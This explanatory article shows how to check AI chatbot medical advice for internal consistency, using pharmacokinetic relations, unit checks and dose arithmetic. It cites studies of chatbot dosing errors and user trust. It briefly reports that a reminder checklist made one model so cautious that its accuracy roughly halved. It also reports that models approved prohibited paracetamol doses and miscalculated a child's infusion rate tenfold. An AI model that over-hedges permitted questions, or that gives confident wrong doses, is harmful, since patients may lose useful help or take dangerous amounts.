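# Using domain invariants to catch impossible claims in AI medical advice

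## Why check medical advice for internal consistency

Consistency checking finds errors in a text by comparing its statements with one another instead of with an outside source. For medical advice from an AI chatbot, this means testing whether the numbers in an answer (doses, times, concentrations, percentages) can all be true together. Hospitals and clinical laboratories run similar checks on their own prescriptions and results. The method suits people without medical training because it requires arithmetic and a few general relations, but often no knowledge of the particular drug.

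Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about an ordinary uncoated tablet: "The drug reaches its highest level in your blood about 6 hours after you take it. It has a terminal half-life of 2 hours, so it clears quickly." The terminal half-life is the time the concentration takes to fall by half during the last phase of its decline. Each sentence could be true of some medicine, but they can't both be true of a tablet that starts to dissolve as soon as the patient swallows it. With a terminal half-life of 2 hours, the standard equation for the time of the peak puts it no later than about 2.9 hours after the dose. A reader can find this conflict without knowing the drug's name.

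### How lay readers judge medical answers

In 2024 KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that 17% of adults asked AI chatbots for health information at least once a month, and that 56% were not confident they could tell whether what a chatbot told them was true. By 2026 the monthly figure was 29%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had done so in the past year. The survey firm SSRS describes KFF's 2026 poll of 1,343 adults as nationally representative.

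The lack of confidence looks justified. People often catch a wrong answer on an everyday subject because they already know something about it. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that patients may lack the expertise to do this with medical advice, where errors tend to be subtle and plausible. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice design in self-diagnosis tools, notes that lay users have "few independent grounds on which to check a recommendation". They are therefore left to judge the answer by how it reads.

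In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well that works for people. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 write its own answers. Based on ratings by four practising physicians, 56% of GPT-3's answers were classed as high accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then selected 30 answers of each kind, plus 30 by HealthTap's doctors, and showed each of 96 online participants ten of these 90 answers without saying who had written them.

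Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. They rated the answers' trustworthiness at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 respectively on a five-point scale. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice (3.85) as the accurate advice (4.00), and the differences in willingness were not statistically significant. Participants may have had some sense of accuracy, but they still accepted most of the inaccurate answers. They had few cues to go on, since the three groups of answers did not differ significantly in length, sentiment or reading difficulty. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right.

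GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the participants were only imagining themselves as patients. A chatbot's writing can also be much easier to recognise than this. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines, evaluators identified the chatbot's answers in 98.6% to 100% of cases, perhaps because its median answer was 186 words long, compared with 77 for the physicians. But knowing that a chatbot wrote an answer doesn't show whether the answer is right, and it can even bias experts. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know it found no significant difference.

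A larger trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), examined decisions instead of ratings. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Each participant listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose a course of action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses per group.

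Working alone with the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

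Some of that loss happened because users left out symptoms, and some because they had trouble judging the chatbot's answers. The models gave an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have worked nearly as well.

The transcripts that Bean and colleagues read also contain errors that are easier to check. One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. A reader can spot this inconsistency without medical knowledge. As an informal consistency check, one participant appears to have deliberately withheld some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

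The models in that trial date from 2024. Newer ones know more but still make serious mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports major safety errors from all three models tested on respiratory questions, including GPT-5.5. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will lead to better decisions by their users.

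A chatbot's tone doesn't help readers spot bad advice either. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) summarises an audit in which five chatbots gave uniformly confident answers with few caveats and refused two of 250 questions. Participants in an Indian study, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), often judged a chatbot by whether it talked like their doctors, and repeatedly took advice to rest as a failure to treat them.

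Researchers at the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University tested how a chatbot's manner affects trust in its health advice, the Russian newspaper Век (2026) reported in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*. They showed 477 US adults a scripted conversation with a health assistant that included false claims. Greetings, small talk and letter-by-letter typing raised trust in the answers, including the false ones, although participants did not think the chatty version was more accurate. Trust dropped when participants checked the claims, but barely changed when they had a "verify" button that did nothing. Half of the 122 participants who could choose whether to check the claims skipped the check.

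People may check medical advice even less often outside the laboratory. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an online survey of 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed the advice. Cross-checking requires a second source and the patience to read it, while a consistency check can start from the answer alone.

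Readers are less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself, but most still accept it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult general-knowledge questions together with answers from a fictitious AI. Some of the wrong answers came with inconsistent explanations, which contained statements that could not all be true. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the two populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes just under half. Participants accepted a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it was inconsistent. Dividing the two population figures, by hand or with a program, would have caught the Brazil error every time.

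### What a violation proves, and what a pass leaves open

An invariant is a relation between quantities that must hold whatever their values, given stated assumptions. For any drug taken in equal doses, for example, the daily total is the size of one dose times the number of doses per day. A hard constraint is an invariant whose violation proves that at least one statement or assumption is wrong. Examples include the limit on the time of the peak and the rule that no more than 100% of a dose can reach the blood.

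A reference limit is a boundary that comes from clinical knowledge rather than logic alone, such as the usual adult maximum of 4 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) a day. It can have legitimate exceptions, since doctors deliberately exceed the usual maximum for some drugs and monitor the patient. Reference limits and hard constraints catch different mistakes. Advice to take two 1-gram paracetamol tablets four times a day, "8 grams in total", adds up correctly but could destroy someone's liver. A dose above a reference limit is a reason to ask a pharmacist before taking anything, whereas an answer that breaks a hard constraint must contain an error, regardless of its source.

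When statements and assumptions together imply a relation that fails, at least one of them is false, but the violation doesn't show which. In the invented answer about the tablet, the half-life might be wrong, since a half-life of 5 hours would move the latest possible peak to about 7.2 hours and remove the conflict. The peak time might be wrong instead. Or both numbers might be right and the assumption wrong, because the tablet has a coating that holds the drug back until the tablet has left the stomach. Choosing between these explanations takes outside information, such as the package leaflet. Without it, keeping whichever number looks more plausible would be a guess.

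The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a West Health-Gallup survey of about 5,600 US adults. It wrote that one in four people use chatbots for health information, and that 14% "of them", or about 14 million people, had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen because of the AI's answers. If 14 million is 14%, the whole group is 100 million people, but a quarter of American adults is about 67 million. The 14% may refer to a wider group, such as everyone who has ever asked a chatbot about their health, or one of the figures may be wrong. We can't tell which from the arithmetic, but the mismatch is reason enough to check the original survey before repeating the number.

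Passing a consistency check proves far less than failing one, because invented numbers pass whenever they fit each other. For example, "Peaks after 1 hour, terminal half-life 2 hours" satisfies the constraint even if the drug's true half-life is 20 hours.

A consistency check flags an answer if it breaks a relation and passes it if all the tested relations hold. Many answers leave the check unresolved because they give nothing to compare, such as a half-life without a peak time. One of the HealthTap questions in the study by Shekar and colleagues was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor's answer was no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drain. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That advice contains no number and no contradiction, so arithmetic could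 not flag it.

Soundness and coverage describe how good a check is. A sound check flags only real errors, though it may miss many. Coverage is the share of harmful errors that a set of checks can detect. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that never flags anything is sound but has no coverage. Soundness also depends on the check's assumptions. A program that applied the peak-time limit to every tablet would raise false alarms about coated ones, so to stay sound it has to return "unresolved" when the tablet type is unknown.

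Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations they prepared for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. A perfect contradiction-finder would thus have raised no false alarms and missed three quarters of the errors. Those figures shouldn't be applied to medicine, because the sample is tiny and the researchers got the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT to argue for a wrong answer, which may produce more or fewer contradictions than ordinary mistakes do.

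### One tablet, followed over time

Most of the relations that an answer about a drug can break are between a few quantities from pharmacokinetics, the study of how the amount of a drug in the body changes over time. The example of a hypothetical 500 mg tablet can introduce all of these quantities.

Only part of a 500 mg oral dose reaches the general circulation, because some of the drug never crosses the gut wall and the liver breaks down some more before it gets there. The fraction that reaches the general circulation is the bioavailability, F. If F is 0.8, 400 mg gets through.

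Absorption takes time. In the simplest model, the drug enters the blood at a rate equal to the absorption rate constant, ka, times the amount still to be absorbed. If ka is 1 per hour, about 63% of the drug is absorbed in the first hour rather than all of it, because absorption slows as less drug remains.

As the drug enters the body, its concentration (the amount per litre of blood or plasma) rises by an amount that depends on how widely the drug spreads. The volume of distribution, V, is the volume the drug would fill if its concentration everywhere were the same as in plasma. Because V is a calculated figure, it can be larger than the volume of the whole body for a drug that collects in fat or muscle. If V is 40 litres, 400 mg entering all at once would produce a concentration of 10 mg per litre.

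Meanwhile, the body has begun to remove the drug, mostly through the liver and kidneys. Clearance, CL, is the volume of blood or plasma freed of drug per unit time. If clearance is 6.9 litres per hour and the drug behaves as if it filled 40 litres, the body removes it at a rate of about 17% per hour. This fraction is the elimination rate constant, k. The elimination half-life, t½, is the time the body takes to remove half the drug. It equals 0.693 divided by k, or about 4 hours for this drug.

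At first the drug enters the blood faster than it leaves. Absorption then slows as the gut runs out of drug, while elimination speeds up as the concentration rises. The concentration peaks when the two rates are equal. For this tablet, the time of the peak (Tmax) is about 2.1 hours and the peak concentration (Cmax) is about 6.9 mg per litre. Cmax has to be below 10 mg per litre, because by Tmax some of the drug has already left the blood and some is still in the gut.

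After the peak, the concentration falls slowly while the gut is still supplying a little drug, then halves every 4 hours, from 3.0 mg per litre at 8 hours to 1.5 at 12. The terminal half-life is measured from this last stretch. It usually matches the elimination half-life, as it does for this tablet, but when a tablet releases its drug more slowly than the body can remove it, the terminal half-life reflects the rate of absorption instead. The area under the whole curve, the AUC, measures total exposure to the drug and is about 58 mg·h per litre. A slower-dissolving tablet with the same bioavailability and clearance would give a flatter curve with the same area.

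No curve of this shape can peak at 6 hours and have a 2-hour terminal half-life. The slower of the two processes, absorption or elimination, sets the terminal half-life, so neither can have a half-life longer than 2 hours. Six hours is three 2-hour half-lives, so by then at most an eighth of the absorbable drug would still be in the gut, and the blood would have been losing drug faster than it gained it for at least three hours.

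## Extracting the numbers and checking units and arithmetic

The conflict between a 6-hour peak and a 2-hour half-life is easy to see because the two numbers are side by side. Chatbots often scatter numbers over several paragraphs, switch units and omit details needed to check them. A reviewer therefore lists the numbers first, then checks the units and arithmetic before checking the pharmacokinetics.

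### From sentences to records

Suppose a parent asks about ibuprofen and a chatbot answers: "For your 12 kg son, give 10 mg/kg by mouth every 8 hours. That's 120 mg, or 12 mL of the 100 mg per 5 mL liquid, and 360 mg a day." The answer contains seven numbers worth recording.

| Quantity | Value | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body weight | 12 | kg |
| Dose by weight | 10 | mg/kg per dose |
| Interval between doses | 8 | hours |
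| Single dose | 120 | mg |
| Volume per dose | 12 | mL |
| Strength of the liquid | 20 (100 in 5 mL) | mg/mL |
| Daily total | 360 | mg/day |

Each record also needs the conditions under which the number holds: the drug and its salt, the route, the formulation, the patient, and whether the number describes a single dose or repeated doses. The seven numbers here share one set of conditions. Numbers in longer answers often don't, so two numbers can seem to conflict when both are right. For example, a tablet with 500 mg of metformin hydrochloride, a diabetes medicine, contains 390 mg of metformin itself.

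The name of a quantity can mislead too. *Automated Extraction of Pharmacokinetic Parameters from Structured XML Scientific Articles* (Ampadi Ramachandran, Tell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table with three half-lives for one drug in the same six goats: 0.53, 6.07 and 9.96 hours. Each describes a different part of the drug's movement through the body, so a value recorded only as "half-life" could be compared with the wrong one. The same table gives clearance as 19.38 mL/h/kg, while another table gives a predicted clearance of 7.2 mL/min/kg for losartan, a blood pressure drug. The losartan figure looks smaller but is about 22 times as large, because 7.2 mL a minute is 432 mL an hour.

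If a field is missing, any check that depends on it stays unresolved. Without the boy's weight, nobody can compare 10 mg/kg with 120 mg. Weights are missing in clinics too. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study from Saudi Arabia, had weights for only 433 of 545 children with prescriptions. If someone fills such a gap with a typical value, the check tests that guess as much as the advice.

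Chatbots often fail to notice these gaps. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, asked eight language models 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. The researchers marked 42 of the questions as ambiguous, mostly because a necessary fact was missing. One person, for example, wanted to take another 500 mg of paracetamol but didn't mention when they had taken the first. The models recognised between 7.1% and 78.6% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6-terra recognised the most, but its score dropped to 66.7% when the researchers added facts from the drug labels to the prompt. A checklist that reminded models to look for missing information helped all eight, but it made GPT-5.4-mini so cautious that its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%.

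### How accurately language models extract the numbers

A person can fill in the table for a short answer by hand, but a program that relies on fixed text patterns handles ordinary language poorly. Kousar and colleagues wrote a checker that used such patterns to find drug names, doses and times. It could process 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 right.

Language models do much better. In *Prior-Fitted Functional Flow*, Ojeda, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-5-nano to screen 200 papers and turn 114 drug trials into records of dose, route, formulation, Cmax, Tmax and AUC, all for 31 US cents. They then discarded records with missing units or a peak concentration later than the last blood sample.

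*AutoPK* (Sholehrasa, Ghanaatian and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of accuracy on pharmacokinetic quantities. Its tables, taken from scientific articles, used 338 different labels for half-life alone, and weaker models sometimes misread "CL" (clearance) as creatinine level. The researchers scored models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented entries. GPT-4o mini scored 0.85 to 0.91, depending on the quantity. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at 0.89 to 0.95, within a system that first identified the labels for the wanted quantity and then removed irrelevant rows. With the smaller Gemma 27B, the same system cut the share of invented entries from at least 60% to between 8% and 14%.

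These scores may hide some of the errors that matter most for dosing. Sholehrasa and colleagues counted two numbers as a match if their written forms were more than 80% similar, and by that rule 26499 matches 264990.

Other studies used different texts and mostly found accuracy around 90%:

- *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had models extract binding constants and experimental conditions from 18 papers. Three leading models all gave the correct answer in all five runs for 87.7% of the items. Two of the papers existed only as images, and the text-recognition software had corrupted their exponents, which can change a value by powers of ten.
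- In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), accuracy for drug names, doses and units in clinical documents was above 90%. For doses it was 87% on documents from other institutions.
- *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) used posts written by patients. GPT-4.1-mini reached an F1 of 0.969 for medicine names, but models had more trouble with details such as the severity and timing of side effects.
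- The best open model in *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) handled 93.4% of health records with 93.0% accuracy. Models often failed to turn a dosing schedule into daily and total amounts.

Small extraction error rates add up because a check usually needs several numbers, even though a chatbot's answer is probably easier to read than a scientific table. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model reads the inputs from a patient's notes and a program does the calculation. The model extracted 97.47% of the inputs correctly. The calculations needed about six inputs on average, so if mistakes were independent, only about 86% of cases would have every input right. A misread input doesn't always change the result,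 and extraction errors accounted for 80 wrong answers in the 1,100 test cases.

A misread number can also make sound advice look contradictory. One safeguard is to store the exact words behind each number. When Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) collected vital signs from patient notes for *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, they had the model return the original wording with each value and reran the extraction if that wording did not appear in the note. This stops invented values, but a real number can still end up under the wrong heading. Anyone who gets a flag should first reread the original sentence.

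### Checking units, conversions and totals

Units follow the rules of algebra. Multiplying mg/kg by kg gives mg, and dividing mg by mg/mL gives mL. Both sides of an equation must have the same kind of unit, so a half-life must be a time and a clearance must be a volume per unit time, sometimes per kilogram of body weight. "A clearance of 4 hours" is wrong for any drug. A program should distinguish kilograms of body weight from kilograms of drug, or it will treat mg/kg/h as the same kind of quantity as an elimination rate constant, which is measured "per hour".

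Most conversions are fixed. A gram is 1,000 milligrams, a milligram is 1,000 micrograms, and a 1% solution contains 10 mg per mL. But the size of an international unit depends on the substance. One microgram of vitamin D is 40 units, but that conversion doesn't apply to insulin. If the answer doesn't make the substance clear, the conversion is unresolved.

The ibuprofen answer allows three checks:

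- **Dose by weight:** 10 mg/kg × 12 kg = 120 mg, which matches.
- **Daily total:** a dose every 8 hours is 3 a day, and 3 × 120 mg = 360 mg, which also matches.
- **Volume:** 12 mL × 20 mg/mL = 240 mg, twice the stated dose.

The last result is a warning of a possible error. The volume would be right for a liquid with 50 mg in 5 mL, so the parent should check the strength on the bottle and ask a pharmacist before giving any medicine.

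These relations have exceptions that a poorly designed check would report as errors. Rounding is the most common. "13 mg" can stand for anything from 12.5 to 13.5 mg, and nobody can take 3.7 mg of a medicine that comes in steps of half a milligram. This problem arose with tacrolimus, which prevents rejection of a transplanted kidney. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) classed ten of an AI tool's answers as rounding errors, although no available dose fell within the calculated range of 3.6 to 3.9 mg. With ranges, a check should flag an error only when the two sides of a relation don't overlap after allowing for rounding.

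Body weight can also mean more than one thing, because some formulas use an ideal weight calculated from height. One patient in the test by Zhong and colleagues was an 87-year-old man who weighed 48 kg and had an ideal weight of 59.6 kg. A standard formula for kidney function gives about 25 mL per minute with his actual weight and 31 with his ideal weight.

Multiplying the dose by the number of intervals in a day can give the wrong daily total when people take a medicine only as needed. According to the US label that Kousar and colleagues used, adults can take 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol (paracetamol) every 6 hours, but no more than 3,000 mg in 24 hours. Four doses would make 4,000 mg, so a program that multiplied would flag a correct label. The label is consistent because the daily maximum is a separate limit, and the patient may have to skip a dose to stay within it. Multiplication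 works only for a fixed schedule of equal doses. If the doses differ, as when a treatment begins with a larger one, the reviewer has to add them up.

### Tenfold and thousandfold errors

It is easy to miss a decimal point and read ".5 mg" as 5 mg or "5.0 mg" as 50 mg. Confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose by a factor of 1,000. When a relation fails, dividing the larger side by the smaller often suggests which error occurred.

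| Ratio between the two sides | Possible slip |
| --- | --- |
| 10 or 100 | Misplaced decimal point or extra zero |
| 1,000 | Milligrams and micrograms, or grams and milligrams |
| 60 | Per minute and per hour |
| 24 | Per hour and per day |
| 2.2 | Pounds and kilograms |
| The patient's weight in kg | Total dose and dose per kilogram |
| The number of doses a day | Single dose and daily total |

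The two doses in "Take 0.5 mg (50 micrograms) of levothyroxine" differ by a factor of 10, since 0.5 mg is 500 micrograms. Levothyroxine is a thyroid hormone with usual doses of about 25 to 200 micrograms a day, so the milligram figure is probably the wrong one. Checking the arithmetic catches such an error only if the answer gives the dose in two units. "Take 100 mg of levothyroxine once a day" gives it in one, so only a reference limit can catch the thousandfold overdose.

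People make large dosing errors too, especially under pressure. In *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, a randomised trial of simulated resuscitations of children, staff got 36.2% of doses wrong by more than 10% with conventional methods and 15.5% with a dosing app.

### Six chatbots and three patients with kidney failure

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on antibiotic doses that are difficult even for specialists. The kidneys clear many antibiotics, so a patient with kidney failure may need a much lower dose, but dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, also removes some of the drug. The researchers wrote three cases: a 25-year-old woman with kidney failure who was not on dialysis, an 11-year-old boy on continuous kidney replacement therapy (a slow, round-the-clock form of dialysis), and a 2-year-old girl on the same therapy at a very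 high flow. The woman and the boy needed cefepime, and the girl needed meropenem.

Between July and September 2025, six investigators each put all three cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, OpenEvidence and Perplexity. They used the free versions, except that two investigators had institutional subscriptions to Copilot. The researchers had agreed beforehand on the right regimens, based on the literature and their own clinical experience. An answer agreed fully if its dose, interval and infusion time matched the agreed regimen, and partially if only the daily total matched.

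Mean agreement was 63%. OpenEvidence, which specialises in medical literature, reached 94%. Claude, Copilot and Perplexity each reached 69%, ChatGPT 50% and Gemini 28%. These figures depend on the standard used. Against Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals use, Claude's agreement was only 28% and Gemini's 6%.

Each investigator also ran every case through one chatbot three times, in fresh browser sessions. The recommended daily dose varied by 0 to 1000% of the lowest answer, so the highest dose could be 11 times the lowest. The average variation was 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT. Disagreement between runs can itself be a warning sign.

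ChatGPT used pharmacokinetic equations in 83% of its answers. OpenEvidence, which agreed best with the literature, never used them, so it gave readers the least working to check. The equations nearly always suited the question, but there were occasional mistakes in the arithmetic.

They describe one of these in detail. The girl weighed 10 kg, and Claude recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion. It gave the equivalent rate as 13–17 mg/kg/h. The conversion takes two steps:

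- 320–400 mg/day ÷ 10 kg = 32–40 mg/kg/day
- 32–40 mg/kg/day ÷ 24 hours = 1.3–1.7 mg/kg/h

Claude's figure of 13–17 mg/kg/h is ten times too high. Dividing the daily dose by 24 gives 13–17 mg/h, which must still be divided by the girl's weight to get mg/kg/h. The error looks like a misplaced decimal point only because she weighs 10 kg. For the 35 kg boy, the same mistake would have made the rate 35 times too high. A nurse who set a pump to 13–17 mg/kg/h would give the girl about 3,100 to 4,100 mg a day instead of 320 to 400.

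Changing the unit to mg/h makes the arithmetic correct, but the dose is still wrong. Hambrick and colleagues put the consensus in the literature at 80–120 mg/kg/day, or 800–1,200 mg a day for this child. Claude's daily dose was between about a quarter and a half of that, which might not control the infection. The consensus dose works out to 3.3–5 mg/kg/h, which is between the rate Claude gave and the rate its daily dose implied. A reader who spotted the contradiction and kept either figure would therefore still have the wrong dose.

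The case description also fails a check. It gives the girl's body surface area as 0.3 m², and Claude correctly used this to scale the machine's flow to about 1,390 mL per hour. A common formula for surface area in square metres is √(height in cm × weight in kg ÷ 3,600). By this formula, a 10 kg girl with a surface area of 0.3 m² would be 32 cm tall, shorter than a newborn. A 10 kg child who is 85 cm tall has a surface area of about 0.49 m², and the flow would then be about 2,250 mL per hour.

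*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* also tested kidney-adjusted dosing, using 100 older patients. Average quality scores ranged from 43.3% for Gemini to 79.1% for ChatGPT, and were generally lower for patients who took more medicines.

### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

They do, though probably less often. Bizer and colleagues tested a GPT-4 tool with a hospital's dosing rules in its prompt. It miscalculated the final dose in 20.8% of 288 simulated cases, and in 14.9% after the researchers tightened the prompt. A few answers also split the daily total wrongly between morning and evening.

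*Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* compared several generations of models on the Child–Pugh score, which grades liver disease by adding up points for five findings. With a short prompt, GPT-4 got 13.2% of the scores wrong, o3 got 2.8% wrong, and the newer GPT-5.4 got 4.7% wrong. Nguyen and colleagues gave 17 models, including GPT-5, questions about series of vital-sign readings. Most models retrieved a single value correctly more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on tasks such as finding when a reading first crossed a threshold or counting abnormal readings.

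In the test by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9% of the doses that the label rules prohibited. Adding the label facts to its prompt raised its overall accuracy from 54.8% to 67.0%, but it still approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses, so missing knowledge of the rules doesn't seem to explain these approvals. The older GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because it checked only the daily total of 4,000 mg and overlooked the limit of 1,000 mg per dose. Models newer than GPT-5.6-terra may do better.

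Models make fewer mistakes in medical calculations when code does the arithmetic. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the small model answered 69.46% of the calculations correctly on its own and 86.73% when it only had to supply the inputs to programs written by GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run its own Python code, scored 86.24% on the same benchmark in a separate evaluation.

Most of the remaining errors come from misread notes or faulty programs, not slips in arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues found 80 wrong answers caused by misread notes and another 66 in which every input was right but the program applied a wrong rule, unit or rounding convention, or gave the result in the wrong form. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the formulas or correcting its code against examples, the programs gave the right answer in only 74.45% of cases, even with perfect inputs.

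One program had to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone into the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. It matched the letters "cortisone" inside "hydrocortisone" and used the ratio for cortisone, a different drug, so it returned 4.89 mg instead of about 6 mg. A reader who repeats the calculation, 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 25, will also get 4.89 and would have to know that the 25 should be 20 to find the mistake.

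## Checking half-life, absorption rate and time to peak together

An answer can have the right units and correct arithmetic and still describe something impossible. In the invented answer, the tablet's blood level peaks at 6 hours and its terminal half-life is 2 hours. Both numbers are times and there is no arithmetic to check, so showing that they conflict requires a model of how a dose enters and leaves the blood.

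### The Bateman function

The simplest model that produces a peak has two containers, the gut and the body. Drug leaves each container at a rate proportional to the amount still in it, which pharmacologists call a first-order process. The body counts as one compartment, meaning drug arriving from the gut spreads through the whole volume of distribution, V, at once.

Deriving the equation for the concentration takes four steps. In these steps, t is the time since the dose and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

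1. The gut starts with F × dose, the part of the dose that will reach the circulation. Its contents shrink at the rate ka, so at time t it holds F × dose × e^(−ka·t).
2. The body gains ka × (amount in the gut) and loses k × (amount in the body) per unit time. The amount in the body changes by the difference.
3. Multiplying both sides of that equation by e^(k·t) gives a form that integrates directly. The amount in the body comes out as F × dose × ka/(ka − k) × (e^(−k·t) − e^(−ka·t)).
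4. Dividing by V gives the concentration, C:

C = [F × dose × ka] / [V × (ka − k)] × (e^(−k·t) − e^(−ka·t))

For the 500 mg tablet in the first section, F × dose is 400 mg, V is 40 litres, ka is 1 per hour and k is 0.173 per hour. The equation gives 3.0 mg per litre at 8 hours, as before.

Pharmacologists call this curve the Bateman function. In 1910 the mathematician Harry Bateman solved the same kind of equations for radioactive decay, where one isotope turns into another that also decays. Murray Lyon derived the curve for drugs in a 1923 paper on adrenaline, as Weiss (2023) recounts in *Is the One-Compartment Model with First Order Absorption a Useful Approximation?* More than 3,000 studies of how drug levels vary between people have since used it.

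At the peak the concentration is neither rising nor falling, so the two exponential terms must be shrinking equally fast: k × e^(−k·t) = ka × e^(−ka·t). Rearranging gives e^((ka − k)·t) = ka/k, and taking logarithms gives the time of the peak:

Tmax = ln(ka/k) / (ka − k)

The dose, the bioavailability and the volume have all dropped out. In this model, two tablets produce a peak twice as high as one tablet does, at the same time. (If ka and k are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, but the curve itself is well behaved and peaks at 1/k.)

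### Checking three numbers

Suppose an answer gives a drug an elimination half-life of 6 hours, an absorption rate constant of 1.0 per hour and a peak 8 hours after the dose. The check is short:

- k = 0.693 ÷ 6 = 0.1155 per hour
- ln(1.0 ÷ 0.1155) = 2.16
- 1.0 − 0.1155 = 0.8845 per hour
- Tmax = 2.16 ÷ 0.8845 = 2.4 hours

The answer fails because the stated peak is more than three times too late. Any two of the numbers determine the third, so changing one of them would make all three consistent. The peak could be at 2.4 hours, or ka could be 0.135 per hour, less than a seventh of the stated value. If the peak and ka were both right, the half-life would have to be about 86 days.

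A pocket calculator is enough to find Tmax from the half-life and ka. Finding ka from the half-life and Tmax is harder because ordinary algebra can't isolate it in the formula. A spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. Malnoë, Fardel and Le Corre (2022) used a special function called Lambert W in *Involvement of Transporters in Intestinal Drug–Drug Interactions of Oral Targeted Anticancer Drugs*, a study of how other medicines change the absorption of cancer drugs.

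Advice for patients rarely includes ka, which appears mostly in research articles. It gives half-lives and peak times much more often, so a check that needs only those two is more useful.

### A limit from two numbers

Call the slower of the two rates s, and let r be the faster rate divided by the slower one. The faster rate is then r × s, and the formula for the peak becomes:

Tmax × s = ln r / (r − 1)

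The right-hand side can't exceed 1, because ln r and r − 1 are both zero when r is 1, and ln r grows more slowly than r − 1 as r increases. Tmax therefore can't exceed 1/s. The slower rate sets the terminal half-life at 0.693/s, so 1/s is 1.44 terminal half-lives.

| Faster rate ÷ slower rate | Time of peak, in terminal half-lives |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
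| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.07 |

For a terminal half-life of 2 hours, the limit from the first section is 2 × 1.44 = 2.9 hours. A peak at 6 hours exceeds this limit and would require a terminal half-life of at least 6 ÷ 1.44 = 4.2 hours.

The limit is lenient because a drug reaches it only when absorption and elimination are equally fast. The answer with the 8-hour peak and the 6-hour half-life fails the three-number check but passes this one, because its peak is below the limit of 6 × 1.44, or 8.7 hours.

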